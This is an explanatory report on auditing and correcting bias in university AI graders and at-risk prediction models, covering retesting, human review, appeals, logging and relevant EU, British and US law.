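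A correction can also favour the wrong group. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey and colleagues tried six after-training corrections on records from an Ontario college, where the model already gave international students better predictions than domestic ones. The researchers' setup for two of the methods treated the smaller group as disadvantaged, so these methods favoured international students further. With one of them, the share of non-completing international students whom the model missed rose from 56% to 77%. An engineering department could easily make the same assumption about women, so it should use its own audit to decide which group a correction should favour.

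The best way to correct marks may be to adjust everyone's in the same way, without using gender. If a grader pulls marks towards the middle, stretching them back out removes the average loss to the group with better reports. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) recommends estimating such errors from a small set of human-marked essays. But some graders compress a ten-mark range in human marking into three marks. Undoing that would more than triple the random error in each mark, so the only real remedy is a better grader.

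Adding marks for a group is a last resort. Gayed suggests that calibration could correct the lower scores for some first-language groups, but only after someone has shown that those scores reflect bias rather than weaker essays.

### Revising a language-model grader

A department that uses a commercial language model can rewrite the grading criteria and instructions in an afternoon, for example by telling the model to ignore writing style. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* found style penalties despite that instruction but didn't test grading without it, so the instruction may have reduced the penalties or done nothing. To measure its effect, a department should have the model grade the same reports with and without the instruction.

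*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* found that short keyword prompts generally produced more accurate scores than detailed guidelines when models scored several traits of an essay separately. No one seems to have tested which kind of prompt is fairer.

A developer who tunes the model on past work can also change the examples. For the Chilean grader, the developer would naturally add good answers in a narrative style, but the instructors would first have to revise the criteria that penalised narrative. No published trial on engineering coursework has tested either change.

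### Deleting the protected attribute

Withholding a student's group from a model is called fairness through unawareness. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) points out that this prevents direct bias but leaves proxies for the group in place. Narla's evaluations tested this by accident, using two versions of a dataset on 18,692 American law students that differed in their preparation, including whether race was an input. One model's gap in predicted bar-exam passes was 0.351 with race and 0.342 without it.

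Language-model graders have the same problem even when the work is anonymised. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found that GPT-4o made larger scoring errors for non-native writers when it correctly identified them as non-native from their essays.

Including the attribute can help when the same data mean different things in different groups. Suppose students with jobs download everything at once, and that among students active on only three days, 60% of those without jobs fail but only 30% of those with jobs do. If the two groups are equally large, a model without job status as an input gives all these students a 45% risk of failing and flags them all at a 40% cut-off. Adding job status changes the predicted risks to 60% and 30%, so the model stops flagging the students with jobs. A better measure of study would make the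 attribute unnecessary, but the department may not have one.

This argument doesn't extend to marking, where the same work should earn the same mark whoever wrote it. It is also weak when the attribute only shifts the predicted risk of everyone in a group by a fixed amount, because that adds a group average without improving the interpretation of any student's behaviour. *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (2021) calls the choice contentious. A developer can settle it for a particular model by training the model with and without the attribute and comparing the error rates in each group.

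### Testing the corrected model

1. Before making the correction, write down the measure it should improve, the smallest improvement that matters, and the largest loss of accuracy acceptable in any group.
2. Train on one set of students, choose cut-offs or prompts on a second, and test on a third. Next year's class is the best third set.
3. Run the old and corrected versions on the same test students.
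4. Recompute every measure in the original audit for every group, including groups the correction wasn't meant to affect.
5. Compare each group's accuracy with its own accuracy under the old version.
6. Count how many flags or marks changed, and for whom. Check that tutors can handle the new number of flags.

Running the old version again guards against crediting the correction for an improvement it didn't cause. A department usually corrects a model after a year with a large gap, and chance probably contributed to that gap. So the next year's gap will tend to be smaller even if the correction did nothing.

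Small groups can also distort the retest. In Narla's criminal-justice data, the largest difference in error rates between any two racial groups was 1.00, the maximum possible. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 test records, one of which had a single member, reduced the difference to 0.30. The auditor should still report results for small groups of students, but shouldn't use those results to judge whether the correction worked.

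The comparison within each group matters because a gap can close when results get worse. McConvey and colleagues give a clear example from 42,138 test records. One correction aimed to treat successful women and men equally, and another to flag both at the same rate:

| | Completers flagged: women, men | Non-completers missed: women, men |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 3%, 7% | 56%, 41% |
| Equal treatment of completers | 0.2%, 0.5% | 84%, 73% |
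| Equal flag rates | 41%, 37% | 12%, 12% |

The first correction nearly eliminated the gap among completers by flagging hardly anyone, so most struggling students of both sexes were left off the tutors' list. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre". They also reject the second correction because it flags about half of all students, which would mean 100 for each adviser at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students. That objection is fair if every flag requires a meeting. If a flag only triggers a friendly email, missing 12% of non-completers instead of about half could be well worth the false alarms.

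The design course's grader is easier to retest than the at-risk model. If the correction's changes to individual marks have a standard deviation of three marks, grading next year's 120 reports with both versions would reliably detect a change of about two marks in the gap between women and men. Perhaps four women a year will fail, so to retest the at-risk model the department would need many years of data or other universities' records. Until it has them, replacing a bad input is safer than fitting a correction to four students.

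### Separate cut-offs: correction or unequal treatment?

Suppose a woman and a man both have a predicted risk of 35%, and only the woman gets a flag because the women's cut-off is lower. Supporters of separate cut-offs say this makes up for a model that is worse at finding women who will fail. Opponents say the university is treating two students with the same risk differently because of gender.

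A lower cut-off for women corrects an error if the score is miscalibrated and understates their risk of failing, for example if half of the women scored at 35% fail, compared with 35% of the men. But the university could instead correct the women's scores and keep one cut-off for everyone, which is easier to explain and gives tutors accurate percentages.

If the score is calibrated, the two students have the same known risk. The case for separate cut-offs is then about groups, because with a single cut-off, women who are going to fail are less likely to get help than men who are. The man at 35% can reply that he needs the tutor as much as the woman with the same score. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) cites work on both sides, including a finding that race-blind policies are less efficient in the long run than race-conscious ones and evidence that blindness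 works for some tasks.

When help is easy to provide, a lower cut-off for everyone avoids most of the dispute, because the department identifies more failing women without refusing help to any man. When tutoring places are limited, every place one group gains comes from the other, and the department has to defend that openly, if the law allows it at all. Separate cut-offs are hardest to defend for penalties and marks. For instance, adding three marks to every second-language report would reward writers whom the grader never penalised and give too little to those it penalised most. Having people re-mark the affected reports would correct the actual errors.

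Separate cut-offs also require a recorded group for every student. The Ontario data included 154 students whose gender was non-binary, undisclosed or missing, far too few for a reliable cut-off. One of the methods tested predicts failure for every member of a group with fewer than 20 students in the data used to fit it. A department that uses separate cut-offs therefore has to decide in advance how to treat students who leave the gender question blank.

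## Deciding whether to use the system: human review, appeals and the law

After an audit, a department can use the system, use it with limits or reject it. It should write down the conditions for each decision before seeing the results. It also needs a plan for an inconclusive result, which is the most likely outcome on a course with only 20 women.

A fair assessment compares the software with whatever would happen without it. Suppose an automated grader takes two marks off second-language students' reports for their English, and a test with corrected English shows that lecturers take off three. Rejecting the grader for bias would leave those students a mark worse off. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* makes a similar argument, noting that human markers tire and their standards drift. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions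 in an introductory sociology course* (2025) also treats human marking as fallible, citing evidence of racial and gender bias among teachers.

This argument only works if somebody has measured the human process. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that AI models matched the human degree class about half the time on more than 750 essays. To judge that figure, a department also needs to know how often a second lecturer would have matched the first. The e-Assessment Association cites a project that reached over 91% agreement with benchmark marks, but gives no comparable figure for human markers and no results by group.

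Human marking and automated grading can have the same average bias but spread it differently. A lecturer's dislike of a writing style affects only the reports that lecturer marks, while an automated grader applies the same penalty to every report in that style on every course that uses it. But a department can correct an automated grader in one place, which is easier than correcting a dozen lecturers.

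How much evidence a department needs depends on the stakes. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, argues that the requirement rises with the importance of the assessment and with the software's influence on the result. On the design course, an inconclusive audit could support some uses but not others:

| System | Reasonable use | Use to avoid |
|---|---|---|
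| Automated grader | Comments on drafts, or a check on marks that lecturers gave | Final marks that nobody reviews |
| Peer-rating multiplier | Adjustments of up to 10%, reviewed by the lecturer | Larger adjustments that go straight into the gradebook |
| At-risk model | An offer of help | A note on the student's record, or the loss of a placement |

The department should reject a system if it is more biased than the human process and attempts to correct it fail. It should also reject one that does no better than a simple rule, such as writing to everyone who failed the first quiz.

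### When people check the marks

Universities often plan to deal with bias by having a lecturer approve each mark. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this kind of review with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a clearly wrong mark of 5 out of 10, when the work deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or an AI system, then asked the teachers for their own marks.

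When the mark of 5 was too low, teachers' own marks were still 1.4 points from the correct one on average if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI system had. These averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the remaining error 22% larger, based on a statistically adjusted difference of 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). When the 5 was too high, the label made no clear difference.

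How much of the error survived matters more here than the label. Teachers who could see which answers were right still left about half of a three-point error on a ten-point scale in place, whoever they thought had made it. If a grader takes six marks out of 100 off second-language reports and reviewers restore half, a bias of three marks remains. Reviewers would probably restore less than half, because six marks out of 100 are much harder to notice than three out of ten.

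The label had little effect among science and mathematics teachers. This is mildly encouraging for engineering, but the subgroup results are uncertain and a design report has no list of right answers. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), teachers who used a grading platform didn't treat its marks as final, but they had volunteered for the study.

Reviewers can also add bias. The Greek experiment couldn't show this because it didn't vary the student's group, but proctors in the Duolingo experiment rejected false alerts at different rates depending on the test-taker's nationality. The same could happen with marks. Suppose the grading software is unbiased, but lecturers add five marks to 10% of men's scores and only 4% of women's. Their reviews create an average gap of 0.3 marks in men's favour. To detect this, the department has to keep both the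 software's mark and the final one, and calculate the conditional gap for each.

Lecturers who mark the work before seeing the software's mark can avoid being swayed by it. But Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) cites an acknowledgement in Williamson's paper that a proper human review of every response brings no efficiency gain. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reports a similar early finding from a trial in British universities and colleges, that overseeing AI marks may not save academics any time in the long run.

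Some developers save time by having people review only the marks in which the software has low confidence. This is a weak protection against bias, because software that always penalises a certain style may do so with high confidence. Williamson warns that these confidence measures don't necessarily reflect accuracy.

It is safer for lecturers to mark every report and for the software to flag reports for a second reading, for example when its mark differs from the lecturer's by more than ten. This may improve the marking without saving time. Many automated graders pull marks towards the middle, so the software would mostly flag very good and very poor reports. The department should therefore check whose work gets the second reading.

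### Whether warnings change outcomes

An at-risk flag is useful only if it leads to help that works. The largest study of this examined Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which the state ran from 2012 to 2023. The system used more than 40 features, including race and family income, to predict whether middle-school pupils would finish high school on time. Schools saw a green, yellow or red label next to each pupil's name, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023).

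Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, analysed records of more than 200,000 students to study a system that labels students by their risk of not graduating on time. The system ranked risk well, since nearly 97% of the students it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it labelled high-risk. To estimate the label's effect, the researchers compared students just above and just below a cut-off, who had almost the same risk but different labels. They estimated that the higher-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%, so the label may have had no effect.

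The benefit may also have gone to the wrong students. The predictions were more accurate for non-White students than for White students, but Perdomo and colleagues found that the errors could give White students priority for help over equally at-risk non-White students. They found a similar pattern for disability and for eligibility for free or reduced-price school lunches.

Schools may not have known what to do with the labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no set instructions for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help followed. The study therefore measured the effect of a label plus whatever each school did with it.

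Perdomo and colleagues also summarise two randomised trials in American schools. In the first, in 2014, about half of 73 schools adopted a warning system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools, but suspensions and low grade averages had not changed. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) adds that course failure also fell. The second trial covered 41 schools over two years and had similar results. The evidence from universities is no stronger. *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (Plak and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial at a Dutch university that gave student counsellors risk predictions for first-year students. The predictions identified students at risk, but the counselling didn't reduce dropout or improve results.

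It may be better not to score individuals. In Wisconsin, five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts, and Perdomo and colleagues argue that choosing students by their school and district would have raised graduation rates as much as scoring them individually. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach also makes it clearer what to do. The researchers caution against applying the result to places with a very different social geography. An engineering faculty could still try the idea by adding tutorials to the modules with the highest failure rates, which requires no predictions about individuals.

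A faculty that keeps its at-risk flags can test them without withdrawing help from anyone, by offering tutoring to a random half of the students just below the usual cut-off. If 40% of these students normally fail, reliably detecting a fall to 30% would take about 350 students in each half, so the trial would have to cover many courses or several years.

### A workable appeal route

Appeals correct only the errors that students notice and decide to challenge. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), students were less likely to spot an error when the grader had accepted a wrong answer. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a class of 24 requested no regrades over four AI-assisted assessments and rated the grading 4.0 to 4.2 out of 5. The grading may have been good, or the students may not have thought it worth asking for a regrade.

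Appealing also takes time and confidence. A student with an evening job, or one whose parents never went to university, may accept a mark that another student would dispute. A low number of appeals from a group therefore doesn't show that its marks are right, and appeals can't replace blind checks on a random sample.

Most of the Chilean students surveyed wanted to see the criteria or be able to appeal to an instructor. A department could offer both like this:

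1. Before the deadline, tell students what the software does, what information it receives and who is responsible for the mark.
2. Return a mark and a reason for each criterion.
3. Let students request a re-mark on a short form, free of charge, without having to prove that the software was wrong. State in advance whether the mark can go down.
4. Give the work to a lecturer who hasn't seen the first mark.
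5. If the re-mark reveals a fault that could affect others, check their work too, including that of students who didn't appeal.

For teammates' ratings, the form should have a field for evidence of contribution. Students should also be able to get a mistaken at-risk flag removed and find out who has seen it.

### Logging and repeat audits

For each mark, the department should log the model version, the instructions, the exact text sent to the model, the software's mark, any change by a reviewer and the result of any appeal. For each flag, it should log the predicted risk, the cut-off, the help offered, whether the student took it up and whether she passed. The department needs the record of help to tell whether the model or the tutoring failed.

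Different changes call for different tests:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model version or instructions | The name-swap test, and a comparison with saved reports that people have marked blind |
| Assignment or criteria | The blind marking, on a new sample |
| New cohort | Error rates and calibration, pooled with earlier years if the system is the same |
| New use of the results | The choice of fairness measure, then the tests that follow from it |

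A supplier can change a commercial model without telling the lecturer, so the contract should require notice. Re-running a small set of saved reports every month would catch large changes that the supplier doesn't announce.

Each year the department should publish its fairness measures, the size of each group, the gaps with their confidence intervals, the base rates and the share of marks changed on review or appeal. It should also publish its decision and the reasons for it. It needs to combine or leave out groups so small that readers could identify a student.

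### What the law requires

Few of the laws that apply to universities explicitly order a test for bias. As of December 2026, the main duties are:

| Rule | Is a bias test required? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for developers of high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 | Technical documentation, risk management |
| EU AI Act, for universities that use these systems | No | Human oversight, logs, notice to students; an impact assessment for public bodies |
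| EU data-protection law | Not explicitly | An impact assessment for high-risk processing, and a route to human review |
| British public sector equality duty | In effect, yes | Proper consideration of equality before and during use |
| US federal civil-rights law | No | No discrimination by institutions that receive federal money |
| Ofqual's marking rules | Not explicitly | A human judgement behind each mark |

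### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk uses. According to the European Union's *Recital 56*, an explanatory note in the Act, these include software that evaluates learning outcomes, which covers automated graders. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't name dropout prediction, but at-risk models probably fall under the same heading if their results steer a student's learning. A developer can claim an exemption for some minor tasks and must document the claim. However, under the European Union's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A peer-rating multiplier that only divides one average by another is probably not AI under the Act.

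Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and correct any they find. They will also have to document tests for discriminatory effects in their technical files. A university that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a grader may count as the developer and take on these duties.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for education and the other uses on the same list. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) gives examples of what counts as high-risk.

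The same regulation added Article 4a, which already applies. It lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Gender and family income don't legally count as sensitive data, so ordinary data-protection rules cover them. An auditor who relies on Article 4a must show that other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, would not be enough. The university must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed the data, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Having the registrar run the auditor's script fits these conditions well, but sending students' ethnicity data to a software vendor does not. Article 4a itself doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

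Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers students' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

According to Eduverse's reference edition of the *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, fines for most breaches of operators' duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. People can complain to a national authority and get an explanation of an individual decision based on a high-risk system.

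### Automated decisions and data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside the AI Act and covers simple formulas as well as AI. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only under a contract, under a specific law or with explicit consent. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person must be able to get human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

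A mark that decides whether a student passes the year is probably significant in a way that one weekly quiz mark is not. The design course's multipliers go into the gradebook without review, so Article 22 could apply if they push a student below the pass mark. Having a lecturer click "approve" on 120 marks in ten minutes would not count as meaningful human involvement.

At-risk scores can count as decisions too. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could cover an at-risk score that tutors nearly always follow, if it has serious consequences for the student.

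Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes the British version of Article 22 by permitting more decisions made by software alone. People must still be able to contest significant decisions and have a human intervene, and tighter limits remain for sensitive data.

### Discrimination law in Britain and the United States

The strongest legal reason for a British university to carry out an audit is its public sector equality duty, which requires it to consider how its decisions affect people with protected characteristics. In 2020, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without trying to establish whether the software was biased by race or sex. The case didn't involve education, but a university that buys a grader on the vendor's assurance alone would be in a similar position.

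In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, colour and national origin in institutions that receive federal money. Title IX bans sex discrimination in education, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers disability. These laws apply whether a person or a program sets the mark, but none of them requires a bias test. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs, including students, must show intentional discrimination under Title VI, not just unequal effects. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal effects.

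State AI laws are changing quickly. Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, covered decisions about education enrolment and opportunities and required impact assessments and yearly reviews for discrimination. The legislature postponed it in 2025, so a university there should check the current text. Neither British equality law nor these federal statutes protect students on the basis of family income, so the university usually decides for itself whether to audit by socio-economic status.

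### British rules on AI marking

Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that AI may not be the sole marker of students' work, because its rules require human judgement and AI marking risks bias and error. A notice reprinted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* confirms that the 2026 policy update did not change this. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that the rule also applies when a college marks the work itself. The rule covers engineering qualifications that Ofqual regulates, but not university degrees.

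Universities have a different reason to keep a person involved. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, can't overrule academic judgement, but it can examine facts and procedures. Wonkhe argues that whether an academic formed a judgement at all is a question of fact. In one case, an MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The adjudicator accepted the university's denial, giving more weight to the marker's account than to an AI detector's result. A lecturer who had only approved the software's mark would have a much weaker account to give.
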